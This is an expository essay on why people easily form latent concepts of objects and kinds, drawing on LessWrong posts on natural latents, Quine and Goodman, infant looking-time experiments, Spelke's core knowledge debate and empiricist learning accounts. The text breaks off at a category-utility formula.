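# Intuitive Latent Concepts: Why People Easily Think in Terms of Objects and Kinds

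## What makes a latent variable easy for people to reach

An intuitive latent is something people infer rather than observe, yet find easy to form, think with and name. "This ball" and "dog" are standard examples. A two-year-old receives a continuous, unlabelled stream of light and sound, and finds balls and dogs in it without apparent effort. She could have summarised the same stream in countless other ways, but almost none of them ever occur to anyone. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked why people settle on these summaries. AI researchers now ask too, because they want to know whether a machine that learns about the same world would settle on them as well.

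### Observables and latents

The terms "observable" and "latent variable" come from statistics. An observable is a quantity that a mind or model receives directly, such as the light reaching the eye or the pixels of a video. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that the mind or model infers because it helps explain or predict the observables. Intelligence is the textbook example. Psychologists can't measure it directly, but they posit it as a latent behind test scores and other proxies because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

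A ball is a latent variable, as intelligence is, even though anyone can see a ball. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person actually has visual and perhaps tactile data, which the brain assembles into "this specific ball". When a ball rolls across a floor, its image in the eye shrinks, slides sideways, darkens in the shadow of a sofa and then vanishes. Almost every measurement of the light changes from one moment to the next. A mind that infers a single ball, with a size, a colour and a path, accounts for all these changes at once and can predict where the ball will come out. While the ball is behind the sofa, the light carries no trace of it, so the mind has only the latent variable. The ball is an object in the sense used here, a bounded body that holds together, moves as a whole and continues to exist when hidden.

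The concept of balls in general is even further from the senses. It includes loose facts, such as that balls are mostly round, that a thrown ball flies as a unit, and that a ball may squash a little when it lands, before it bounces or rolls. Balls are a kind, as are dogs. A kind is a class of things that share many properties, so knowing some members helps people predict what new ones will be like. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an earlier post by the same author, says a person has the concept "dog" if she could pick a dog out of a line-up of mammals. It also requires any such concept to yield correct predictions about new examples.

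One member can be a poor guide to its kind. *Natural Latents*, a LessWrong post from March 2024, gives the example of a dog with three legs, although dogs usually have four. People also reason about a kind without knowing most of what its members share. The same post puts the consensus dog genome at about 1.2 gigabytes. No dog owner has memorized it, yet owners expect the next dog to resemble the last in ways they could not list. It is also not obvious which facts belong to which concept. Balls fly as a unit, but so do most solid objects, and an orange is both a fruit and a passable ball. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* acknowledges that little is known about how minds divide such facts among overlapping concepts.

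Latents of both sorts belong to a world model, the internal model with which a person or an AI system predicts its surroundings. Someone who has the concepts "dog" and "ball" can expect the dog to swerve when the ball hits a wall. *Concepts in a probabilistic language of thought* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, 2015) formalizes this idea by treating concepts as combining much as words do in a language, with each combination representing a set of probabilities over the possible states of the world. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* claims only that a probabilistic model describes the behaviour of brains and capable AI systems well, however they work internally, so a brain need not store those probabilities in tables.

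### Easy summaries and hard ones

The phrase "intuitive latents" also comes from that post. Its author was working through research that John Wentworth and David Lorell have published since December 2023 on which concepts different minds would come to share. The author deliberately defines "intuitive" informally, as "easy for a human to reach for", and asks readers to judge which latents qualify by considering their own experience and the example of a toddler.

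A summary can capture real regularities in data and still be useless for human thought. The program gzip, for example, shrinks a file by replacing repeated stretches with short references to their earlier occurrence and by giving common symbols shorter codes. A person looking at the bytes of a video compressed this way cannot tell whether it shows a dog, let alone predict what the dog will do next. One reason is that gzip keeps every detail, including camera noise, whereas "a dog chasing a ball" discards almost all of the video and keeps a few facts from which people can infer a great deal. But discarding detail is not enough to make a summary intuitive. The average brightness of every seventh pixel is short and omits most of the detail, yet it does not help people understand what is happening in the video.

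Intuitive latents are the small share of latents that people find easy to think about, so calling a latent intuitive does not explain why it is easy. For example, it is circular to say that "dog" comes readily to mind because it is an intuitive latent. Wentworth and Lorell's term, natural latent, has a mathematical definition that makes no reference to people, so it could be part of an explanation. The post's author expects natural latents to be a subset of intuitive ones, but this is a conjecture that the definitions alone do not guarantee.

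### Four signs that a concept comes easily

A concept can be easy to reach in several senses, which writers on the subject often don't distinguish. It may appear early in life, it may appear without teaching, people may learn its name from a few examples, and different people may end up with the same concept. A concept can be easy in some of these senses but not others, though "dog" seems to be easy in all four, which is why it is so often used as an example.

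A two-year-old may know exactly what a car-seat buckle does because her parents have shown her twice a day for a year, so she learned the concept early but with a lot of teaching. A fisherman's sense of coming weather can form without lessons but take decades. An adult who plays chess will grasp "fork", an attack by one piece on two others, from a couple of positions, but only because she already knows the game. Almost everyone has the concept "Tuesday" because they share a calendar, even though Tuesdays don't look or sound different from other days.

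Each sign is evidence about something different. Early appearance is some evidence that a concept is built in, but it is far from proof, because a four-month-old has been awake for something like a thousand hours, and a good learner could pick up a lot in that time. If a concept appears without teaching, instruction did not produce it, but ordinary looking and handling still might have. Quick naming shows that the learner was ready for the word, but not how she became ready.

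Agreement between people is the hardest of the four to interpret. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* observes that almost any two people who look at a ball will pick it out and reason about it similarly, and attributes this to humans broadly sharing a cognitive structure, an environment and a training regimen. Any of these three might explain most of the agreement. The agreement may also be looser than it looks. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for words in two domains, then used a clustering method and a statistical estimator borrowed from ecology to infer how many variants of a common concept exist. Two people can both call the same animal a dog and still differ over what else it resembles, so successful conversation is weak evidence that their concepts match in detail.

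### Why there is something to explain

Two philosophers showed in the mid-twentieth century that pointing at a dog and saying "dog" does not fully explain how a child learns the word.

W. V. O. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might equally mean "undetached rabbit parts", a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or rabbithood in general. Pointing at the rabbit does not help, because the linguist would also be pointing at its parts and at a stage of its life. Seeing more rabbits does not help either, since each one has parts and stages too. Quine drew the radical conclusion that no amount of evidence about behaviour could settle the translation. Psychologists took from him the more modest puzzle of why children, who face the same ambiguity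 when they hear a new word, almost always take it to mean the whole rabbit.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (not the Goodman of the 2015 chapter) had raised a related difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date, green and blue respectively, and everyone predicts green.

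Whether "green" or "grue" looks simpler depends on which words a speaker starts with. The natural objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. Goodman answered by adding the word "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", and would object that "green" is the concept with a date in it. Quine's puzzle is about how to divide up a scene, so it bears mainly on objects, while Goodman's is about how to extend a class to new cases, which is what kinds are for. In both puzzles, the data leave the choice open, but nearly everyone chooses the same way.

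### Counting the alternatives

A small calculation shows how far a learner must narrow the possible groupings before seeing any examples. Suppose a child can tell twenty toys apart and hears a new word that names some group of them. The word either applies to each toy or does not, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible groupings, including the group of all the toys and the group of none. If an adult goes through the toys and says whether the word applies to each, every answer rules out at most half of the remaining groupings. Getting from 1,048,576 groupings to one takes twenty halvings, so a child who had ruled out none beforehand would need to be told about all twenty toys.

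After nineteen examples, two groupings remain, and they differ only on the toy the adult has not yet mentioned. A child who considers every grouping equally likely learns nothing about one toy from what she hears about the others, so she can only memorise what she is told.

Suppose instead that she has narrowed the possible groupings to 16 before the adult speaks, perhaps by considering only groups of toys that have the same shape or do the same thing. Four well-chosen examples are then enough for her to sort the rest of the box without help, because each example halves the remaining groupings, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. The task requires twenty halvings in total, and she had completed the other sixteen before she heard the word.

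*Natural Latents* gives the same argument for a one-megabyte image. Such an image is a string of 8,000,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. A rule for which images contain a dog assigns yes or no to each one, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules, and singling out an arbitrary one by example would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled images. According to the post, people need "something like one to five labeled examples". This is a rough everyday estimate, but the argument barely depends on it. A child who needed ten thousand examples of dogs would still need only a vanishing fraction of the number required to single out an arbitrary rule.

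Four examples is a minimum, because a single example may not rule out any of the groupings the child is seriously considering. Parents mostly point at dogs and seldom at things that are not dogs, and a spaniel called Fido fits "spaniel", "dog", "pet" and "animal" equally well. In the extreme case, such as rabbits and rabbit stages, the rival meanings fit exactly the same examples, so no number of examples can separate them. The child also need not rule out any grouping completely. If she only considers some far more likely than others, a few examples will usually be enough, and she can still recover from a bad first guess. She does not have to do all this narrowing before she learns any language, because words she already knows may help prepare her for the next one.

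With those allowances, the count shows that most of the narrowing happens before a child hears the word, but not what causes it. *Natural Latents* concludes too quickly that nearly all of it must come from unsupervised learning, in which people notice statistical patterns in the world without anyone labelling them. The count is equally consistent with genes having done the narrowing before the child sees anything. The post better supports the claim that whatever does the narrowing must lead learners with different experience to nearly the same concept, since people understand one another about dogs although no two of them have met the same dogs.

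### Testing infants who cannot talk

To find out what comes before words, researchers need evidence from infants who haven't learned any. Young infants cannot follow instructions or reach accurately, but they control where they look and for how long. In the early 1960s the psychologist Robert Fantz found that infants look less and less at a pattern they are shown repeatedly, and prefer to look at a new one. Most later methods build on this finding.

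The basic procedure is habituation. An infant sits on a parent's lap in front of a small stage or screen and watches the same display several times. An observer who cannot see the display records how long the infant looks, and a trial ends when the infant has looked away for a set time, often two seconds. The infant looks less over successive trials, and when looking time has fallen to a set level, commonly half of what it was at first, the experimenter changes the display. If the infant starts looking longer again, it has noticed the difference. To test whether infants group animals by kind, the experimenter shows a series of different dogs, then a new dog and a bird. Infants who have formed a grouping that includes dogs but not the bird should look longer at the bird, while those who have only memorised the individual dogs should find both pictures new. The grouping could still rest on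 something as shallow as the outline of the head.

In a violation-of-expectation experiment, the experimenter shows infants one event that is possible and another that is impossible if objects behave as adults think they do, then compares how long the infants look at each. Infants might look longer at the impossible event only because it is a more unusual sight, so a good design makes the possible event the less familiar one. Suppose that infants habituate to a ball that drops behind a screen, which is then removed to show the ball on the floor. The experimenter then adds a shelf above the floor, behind the screen, and drops the ball again. In one test, the screen is removed to show the ball on the shelf, a new position but the only possible one. In the other, the ball is on the floor under the shelf, a familiar position that it could have reached only by passing through the solid shelf.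 Infants who respond only to novelty of position should look longer at the ball on the shelf, while infants who expect solid things to block each other should look longer at the ball on the floor.

The measure is a difference in looking time, usually a few seconds, averaged over a group of infants, and researchers dispute how much knowledge a longer look reveals. It also tests only one of the four signs, early appearance. Experimenters study quick naming in older children by teaching them an invented word such as "dax" for a single object and asking which other objects are daxes. They test newborn animals, whose visual experience they can fully control, to separate what is built in from what infants could learn in a few months of seeing. For AI models, they use the logic of violation of expectation but replace looking time with prediction error, the gap between what the model predicted and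 what the video then showed.

There are four competing explanations for why people reach some latent variables more easily than others. The first is that evolution built the object concept, and perhaps the outlines of some kinds, into the infant mind, so that experience only fills in the details. The second is that infants start with general learning abilities and learn about objects and kinds from regularities in what they see, hear and touch. The third is based on the structure of the world. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* states the hypothesis that most physical systems have short summaries of the information that matters far away from them, and that many different sorts of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries. The fourth is that people divide up the world as they do because of the words their community uses and the things they need to get done.

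## The view that infants start with a built-in object concept

For more than forty years, Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, has made the case that infants start out with an object concept. In *What Babies Know* (2022), she argues that human learning rests on at least six mental systems that people share with other animals and that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. These "systems of core knowledge" each cover one domain: places, objects, number, forms, agents or social beings. If Spelke is right, two-year-olds find balls easily because they have divided the world into objects ever since they could see it.

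### What the object system represents

According to Spelke, the object system treats inanimate bodies as following a few rules. Cohesion means a body's parts stay connected and move together, separately from whatever lies next to it. Continuity means a body travels along an unbroken path. Solidity, which Spelke often lists beside continuity, means two bodies cannot occupy the same place at once. Contact means a body changes its motion only when another body touches it.

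These rules concern things that can't be seen in any single view. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, a system with these rules would still represent the ball, place it somewhere along its path, and expect it to stop at the wall.

Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, borrows a model of how this might work from the cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who compare the system to a video game's physics engine. The engine records each object's size, rough shape, mass, position and motion, and repeatedly computes where everything will be a moment later. It can run forwards to predict where the hidden ball will come out, or backwards to infer which masses and hidden positions best explain what the infant has just seen. The record of objects is a set of latents, and the engine is a small world model. The comparison to a physics engine is a hypothesis about what the system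 computes, and the classic experiments with infants do not test it directly.

Spelke places core knowledge between perception and thought. It works from birth, runs automatically and is closed to introspection, as vision is, but like a belief, it also concerns things that nobody can sense directly, such as the solidity of a box that no one has touched. Such a system would make it easy to think in terms of objects, because it would pick out a ball as one thing before people began to think. They would not have to learn to see the ball that way or choose that summary over others. They would also agree with one another, since everyone would have the same system. Quine's rabbit would be less of a puzzle too, because a child who already sees a whole rabbit has an obvious candidate for the new word's meaning, though the object system would not settle whether the word means this rabbit or rabbits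 in general.

Adults believe that the Earth goes round the sun although nothing touches it, which contradicts the contact rule. Spelke thinks their object system keeps applying the rule anyway, much as a visual illusion persists after the viewer has measured the lines.

### What it leaves out

Infants have a less detailed concept of an object than adults do. In 1978, Spelke described her early results to Henry Gleitman, a senior colleague at the University of Pennsylvania. He told her that babies see "schmobjects" at best, and Spelke now says he was right. Young infants notice and remember colours, textures and shapes but make little use of them to keep track of hidden things. Even ten-month-olds who see a toy duck and a shoe come out one at a time from behind the same screen do not expect to find two objects there.

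Spelke's list of six systems includes no general faculty for sorting things into kinds such as dogs, cups and chairs. The closest is the forms system, which she believes evolved for recognising plants by their branching shapes and learning what they offer as food or shelter. She suggests that children in industrial societies use it to learn about tools and other artefacts instead. This is one of her more speculative proposals, and she calls the forms system the least studied of the six. Dogs would fall under the agent system because they move by themselves, but that system captures what all agents have in common. Newborns, for example, attend equally to the characteristic movements of a person and a hen. Core knowledge could therefore explain why people easily think about a particular object, such as "this ball", but it supplies only some of what they need to form the concept of a kind, such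 as "dog".

Susan Carey also credits infants with core systems for objects, agents and number, but in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she explains later concepts differently from Spelke. Spelke holds that children form new concepts by combining what the core systems provide, and that learning a language allows them to do this. Carey thinks that some concepts can't be built this way and that children acquire them through a process she calls bootstrapping. Her main example is counting. Children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds, which serves as a placeholder until they give it a meaning. They slowly attach the first few words to small sets, and eventually work out that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. This gives them a concept of number that no core system contained.

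Carey and Spelke also disagree about whether core knowledge is a separate kind of cognition. In a 2024 commentary on Spelke's book, Carey argues that core representations are image-like, as perceptual ones are, whereas concepts proper are language-like, so there is no third kind of system between perception and concepts. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, answers that perception already mixes the two formats, because seeing involves unconscious inferences about what caused the light. Both still think that infants start with the ability to represent objects.

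### A rod behind a block

The research began with objects partly out of sight. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, showed four-month-olds a rod with a block in front of its middle, leaving only its ends visible. Once the infants were looking less, the experimenters removed the block and showed them one complete rod on some trials and two short rods, with a gap where the block had been, on others. Infants who had perceived a single rod should find the two pieces new and look at them longer.

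When the rod was stationary, infants' looking time rose equally for both displays, as if they had no settled view of what lay behind the block. This surprised the researchers, because the two ends were the same colour and lined up exactly, and Gestalt psychologists had held that people naturally join such parts into the simplest figure. Partly hidden triangles, spheres and cubes gave the same result. But when the two ends of the rod moved from side to side together, infants looked longer at the broken rod, which suggests that they had perceived a single connected rod. They did so even with a rod above the block and an irregular polygon below it, two shapes whose outer edges did not line up (Smith, 2003).

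Later studies narrowed down what sort of motion matters. *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth*, a 1986 follow-up, reports that vertical movement and movement towards or away from the infant work as well as side-to-side movement. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) then separated the motion of the rod from the motion of its image by seating infants in a moving chair. The rod's image stayed still in the infant's view when the rod moved in step with the chair, and moved when the rod stood still. Infants perceived a connected rod only when the rod itself moved, so they were responding to the motion of a body in space, which they had to infer, rather than to the motion of its image.

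Infants' perception of a single object depends on more than motion. The psychologists Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin reported in 1996 that four-month-olds often fail to perceive one rod if its moving ends are out of line. Kellman and Spelke also went further than their data when they suggested that infants might have an inherent conception of an object, because by four months infants have seen many things whose parts move together and could have learned from them.

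### Objects that are completely hidden

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about eight months do not search for a toy under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not represent hidden things. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that required no searching. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, and the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, about two-thirds of the way through its swing. In the impossible event, the screen completed its swing, passing through the space where the box should have been.

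The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event, even though it showed the full swing they had just grown tired of. The preference disappeared in a control experiment where the box stood beside the screen, out of its way. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) found the same effect at four and a half months, but at three and a half months only among infants who had habituated quickly.

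Spelke, Karen Breinlinger and colleagues extended the method in *Origins of Knowledge* (1992). The earlier example of the falling ball and the shelf comes from this work. Four-month-olds looked longer at the ball on the floor beneath the shelf than at the ball resting on top. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes another of these experiments. Someone held a ball above a gap in a raised surface and dropped it behind a screen, and infants looked longer at a ball on the floor if it was too wide to have fallen through the gap. Infants of only two and a half months reacted similarly when a rolling ball turned up on the far side of a barrier.

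The four-month-olds in the 1992 paper seemed to expect continuity and solidity but not gravity, as they did not look longer when a ball had stopped in mid-air with nothing beneath it. Spelke and her colleagues took this pattern as a sign of an unchanging core of knowledge that children add to later. But infants who learned these expectations from experience might acquire them in the same order, because everything they watch moves along a continuous path, while infants who spend most of the day lying down may see few things fall.

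### Whether longer looking shows knowledge

The rotating screen became the test case for an objection to the whole method. Infants may look longer at an event because it is new, because it is familiar and they have not finished taking it in, or because it contains more movement. The experiment varies the length of the swing and the presence of the box, which makes four possible events.

| Event at test | Possible? | Compared with the habituation event |
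|---|---|---|
| Full swing, no box | Yes | Identical |
| Short swing, no box | Yes | New motion |
| Short swing, box | Yes | New motion and new box |
| Full swing, box | No | Familiar motion, new box |

The main experiment in 1985 compared only the two events with a box behind the screen. Infants who had tired of the full swing should have preferred the short one, so Baillargeon and colleagues took the infants' preference for the full swing as a sign of surprise. But infants who are still taking in an event often prefer to see it again, and these infants may have preferred the full swing only because it was familiar. The shelf experiment is open to the same doubt, because the impossible position on the floor was also the familiar one.

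Susan Rivera and colleagues tested the role of movement in 1999. They left out the habituation phase and found that infants of five and a half months looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was there. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) habituated each of 36 infants to either a full swing with no box, a short swing up to the box or a full swing seemingly through it, then showed every infant all four events. If infants look longer at impossible events, they should have looked longer at the swing through the box whatever they had watched beforehand. Bogartz and colleagues concluded instead that novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked.

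Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen reached a similar conclusion in the same year with eight-month-olds. Their result is a problem for both sides, because many infants are beginning to search for hidden objects by that age, so a test that finds no sign of knowledge may be a poor test.

Baillargeon replied in 2000 that the critics had changed the procedure in ways that could have kept infants from understanding the events, and that the case for early object knowledge never rested on one experiment. In *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning* (2009), Baillargeon, Li and colleagues count longer looking as evidence of an expectation only if the experiment has appropriate controls. The control with the box beside the screen is a good answer to the claim that infants just like more movement. Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner answered the familiarity objection more directly in 2004, with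 positive results from four-month-olds who saw only the test events, without a habituation phase to make anything familiar.

Spelke points out that studies of reaching, as well as looking, support the findings about objects. In one study she cites, by Rachel Clifton and colleagues (1991), infants of about six months learned which sounds went with a large object and which with a small one. When they heard the sounds in the dark, they reached differently for the two objects. A preference for new or familiar sights cannot explain this difference, but these infants were older than the ones in the disputed experiments.

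*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Linette Kunin and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on the dispute. It pooled 76 studies of physical and psychological reasoning, with about 1,900 infants between three and twelve months old. Infants looked longer at unexpected events and also at visually new ones. The two effects were similar in size, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and varied independently, so visual novelty does not account for the response to unexpected events. The evidence on whether journals had favoured positive results was mixed. The rotating-screen experiment is still weak evidence on its own, but the average over 76 studies makes it unlikely that the whole literature rests on the same mistake.

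### What the word "innate" explains

In 2024, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 25 commentaries on Spelke's book, some of which criticized her use of the word "innate". In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) complain that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply the innate product of evolution and so never explains how it develops. Genes do not contain an object concept. Each body has to build its brain amid hormones, sounds and the brain's own activity, any of which might matter. Researchers who find an ability at birth learn when it appeared, but not how it developed. If an animal raised without some experience still has the ability, that shows only that the missing experience was probably not directly involved.

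Spelke replies with a new definition of innateness, prompted by another commentary. A system is innate if it is present and working at the infant's first "effective informational" encounters with the things it applies to, and learned if such encounters shape it. On this definition the object concept can have a long and complicated history in the womb and still count as innate, provided that encounters with objects did not produce it. Spelke rejects Moore and Lewkowicz's wider notion of learning as any functional change that results from experience, because it would count the effects of a concussion as learning. She also rejects their demand that researchers treat every form of stimulation as potentially crucial until it is ruled out, because no experiment could rule out every form. Researchers could not remove the stimulation from an animal's heartbeat, for example, without killing the animal.

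Spelke does offer a possible mechanism. Before mice can see, activity that begins in their retinas simulates the flow of light they will later see as they walk. Spelke suggests that activity deep in the brain might similarly simulate solid bodies moving and colliding, preparing the object system before birth. She acknowledges that this is a guess, and to her knowledge nobody has yet imaged those regions while infants or chicks perform the relevant tasks. Her definition makes innateness testable, most obviously in newborn infants and newly hatched chicks, but Moore and Lewkowicz are right that there is still no account of how the object system develops.

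Other critics think Spelke claims too little. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) argue that six core systems are too few and would add other innate capacities, including ones for grammar and for thinking about what is possible. Spelke answers that the capacity to represent possibilities may be innate but grows out of the core systems. For example, when a rat meets a blocked path, the brain cells that represent places fire in sequences that match the other routes the rat could take.

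### Whether core knowledge is really perception

Brian Scholl, a vision scientist at Yale, doubts that a middle ground between perception and thought is needed. In *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (2024), he suggests that at least some core knowledge may simply be mid-level vision, the stage of seeing that organises light into surfaces and objects before a person thinks about them. Infants would then expect objects to persist, without any reasoning, because that is how the world looks to them.

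His main evidence is that infants and adults have trouble tracking the same kinds of things. Infants struggle to track things that do not hold together, such as poured sand. That finding led vision researchers to discover that adults' visual tracking also suffers when things lose their cohesion, even when one object simply splits into two. Developmental psychologists then tested this in infants and found that breaking a single cracker in two was enough to disrupt their sense of quantity. The match is imperfect. For instance, infants' tracking of objects can depend on the words people use for them, whereas mid-level vision seems largely unaffected by language.

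Spelke's view is now much closer to Scholl's. In 1988 she argued that people learn where an object ends by thinking, much as they learn its market value. She now calls that view wrong, because adults share the infants' system and use it unconsciously. But she still does not accept that core knowledge is perception. She argues that perception improves with practice, whereas core knowledge has the same limits in infants and adults, and that people are conscious of what they see but never of core knowledge itself. She adds that finding the way to a distant place, or remembering how two people are related, is hard to describe as seeing. These examples concern places and people, so they do little to show that the object system is anything more than vision. Scholl notes that visual representations of objects can last through interruptions of at least eight seconds, which is long enough for many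 of the hiding events that infants watch.

Bremner, Slater and Johnson, in *Perception of Object Persistence*, also challenge the claim of innateness, arguing that infants gradually become able to perceive that a thing continues behind whatever hides it. Experiments by their group found that four-month-olds perceive a ball's path as continuous when it passes behind a narrow screen but not a wide one, while six-month-olds perceive it as continuous behind both. A built-in continuity rule should not depend on the screen's width, so the improvement looks like learning. It could also mean that infants have the rule from the start but can't yet remember a hidden ball long enough to apply it.

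## The view that objects and kinds are learned from patterns in experience

Empiricists think that infants learn to see objects, and to sort them into kinds, from regularities in what they see, hear and touch. They need to assume only that the mind starts with general abilities, such as noticing movement and remembering it for a moment, not that it starts blank. Sloutsky (2010), in *Mechanisms of Cognitive Development*, sets out the nativist argument they need to answer. Children must rule out many alternatives to generalise correctly, and the environment gives them too little information to do it, so the constraints must come from inside the child. Sloutsky accepts the logic but asks how anyone knows that the environment gives so little information. By the age of two months, infants have spent several hundred hours looking at the world, and a learner that tries to predict what comes next,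 or to store it briefly, could learn a lot in that time.

### What a learner saves by finding a ball

Suppose a ball rolls across a carpet in a video and covers 100 small patches of the image. A learner that records each patch's movement separately needs two numbers per patch in every frame, one for horizontal movement and one for vertical. Over ten frames, that makes 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 numbers. But the patches all move together, so the learner could instead record one shared movement, which takes 10 × 2 = 20 numbers, plus a list of the 100 patches that share it. The learner needs to record the list only once, so over 100 frames the shared movement would take 200 numbers plus the same list, compared with 20,000 numbers for the separate records.

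Most other groupings save much less. If the learner groups half of the ball with 50 patches of motionless carpet, correcting the shared movement for the carpet over ten frames takes another 1,000 numbers. The learner therefore does best with a group that matches the edges of the ball. This group also lets it infer, when it sees 30 of the patches move left, that the other 70 have moved left too, including any behind a chair leg. A real ball turns as it rolls and looks bigger as it approaches, so describing the shared movement takes a few more numbers per frame, but still far fewer than recording 100 patches separately.

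Gestalt psychologists called this cue common fate. It works because unrelated patches seldom move in the same way for long. It also fits the finding that four-month-olds join the two ends of a partly hidden rod only when the ends move together. But a learner who relied on common motion alone couldn't separate a cup from the table it stands on until somebody picked the cup up, and would wrongly join a ball to its shadow. The learner would need other regularities to correct these mistakes, such as the way a shadow changes shape when it crosses a step.

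It is harder to explain how infants learn that objects persist when out of sight. Renée Baillargeon argued in 1994 that infants learn about objects by contrasting cases that fit an idea with cases that don't. Johnson (2010) points out in *How Infants Learn About the Visual World* that this seems to imply that the idea of persistence is innate, because nobody ever sees an object go out of existence. A learner that makes predictions doesn't need to see that. If it stops tracking a ball that rolls behind a sofa, it makes an error when the ball comes out, and it can learn from that error. In 1999, Denis Mareschal, Kim Plunkett and Paul Harris built a small neural network that learned in this way. They trained it to predict the next position of an object that moved back and forth behind a screen, and with repeated experience it kept track of the object while it was hidden. The network was trained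 on only one object moving along one horizontal path, so the result shows only that such learning is possible. Models trained on video from children's head cameras provide a more demanding test.

### How infants come to see a hidden rod as whole

Scott Johnson has the most detailed account of how infants might learn to perceive objects from experience. He thinks that newborns can detect edges and movement and briefly remember what they saw, but that they see a partly hidden object only as its visible pieces. After watching a rod move behind a box, newborns look longer at a complete rod than at a broken one, as if the complete rod were new to them. Four-month-olds look longer at the broken rod. Two-month-olds show no preference, but they respond like four-month-olds when more of the rod is visible because the box is shorter or has gaps. Showing more of the rod makes no difference to newborns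 in these experiments, though Eloisa Valenza and colleagues reported in 2006 that newborns can fill in hidden parts.

An improvement with age could just as easily come from a maturing brain as from learning, so in 2003 Johnson, Dima Amso and Jonathan Slemmer tried to teach infants directly. Four- and six-month-olds watched a ball travel back and forth behind a box while an eye tracker recorded whether they looked at the far side before the ball appeared there. Six-month-olds often did, but four-month-olds did so no more often than when the ball came out on a random side, and they got worse over the eight trials. Another group of four-month-olds first watched the ball with no box in the way for four 30-second trials, and they anticipated it more often once the box was there. This happened even when the ball had moved vertically in training and horizontally in the test, so the infants had not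 merely practised an eye movement.

Johnson concludes that infants learn by associating a view of the ball's whole path with a view of the partly hidden one, because repeatedly watching the hidden path did not help them. That is plausible, but a nativist can reply that the infants already expected the ball to continue and that training only strengthened their memory of it. In a follow-up by Johnson and Sarah Shuwairi, the benefit of training disappeared after a 30-minute break, but one more training trial restored it. A single trial had no noticeable effect on infants without earlier training, so some trace of the earlier training had lasted. That trace could be a newly learned expectation or, as the nativist would say, a stronger memory.

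Infants also learn about objects through their own actions. Among three-month-olds who watched the rod and box, those who later responded as if they had seen one rod had looked back and forth between its visible ends more than the others. Amso and Johnson found that these infants were also better at finding an odd item among distractors, which suggests that a general skill at directing their eyes helps infants see separate visible parts as one object. Kasey Soska, Karen Adolph and Johnson studied how infants between four and a half and seven and a half months perceive the unseen back of a wedge. Infants who turned objects over while looking at them were more likely to perceive the wedge as solid, but holding objects without looking did not predict this. Infants who had been sitting up for longer did more of this looking and turning. These are correlations, so an unmeasured difference between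 the infants might explain them, but that difference would have to affect some motor skills and not others.

In 2002, Mareschal and Johnson built a neural network that learned to judge whether a partly hidden rod was one object or two, using cues that infants use, such as common motion and the alignment of the visible ends. The researchers had given it detectors for these cues and outputs for "one object" and "two objects". The network therefore learned when to treat two pieces as one object, but it did not have to learn that pieces can belong together.

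### Why people say "dog" before "mammal" or "poodle"

Like objects, kinds let a learner store less. Recording 20 features for each of 100 dogs takes 2,000 entries. A learner that has the kind "dog" can store the 20 usual features once, along with a list of the 100 dogs and any exceptions, such as a missing leg. This saves space only because the features occur together. If barking, fur, tails and wet noses occurred independently, knowing that an animal barked would not help predict its other features. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis proposed in the 1970s that categories tend to follow these correlations in a way that makes the categories as easy as possible to tell apart.

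People can group the same animal at several levels. A poodle is also a dog, a mammal and an animal, but people usually call it a dog. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) call this middle level the "basic level" in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. It is the most general level at which members still share many features, have similar shapes and are used with similar movements. For example, people sit on almost all chairs in the same way, but there is no one way to use furniture. Tversky and Hemenway argue that parts are especially important in determining this level. Chairs have seats, legs and backs, but it is hard to name a part that all furniture has.

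Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level partly by cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some feature. But a furry thing is always at least as likely to be a mammal as a dog, because every dog is a mammal, so cue validity alone favours the widest category. The reverse probability, that a member of the category has the feature, tends to favour narrow ones. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, combined the two considerations in a measure called category utility:

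P(c) [Σ P(f|c)² − Σ P(f)²]

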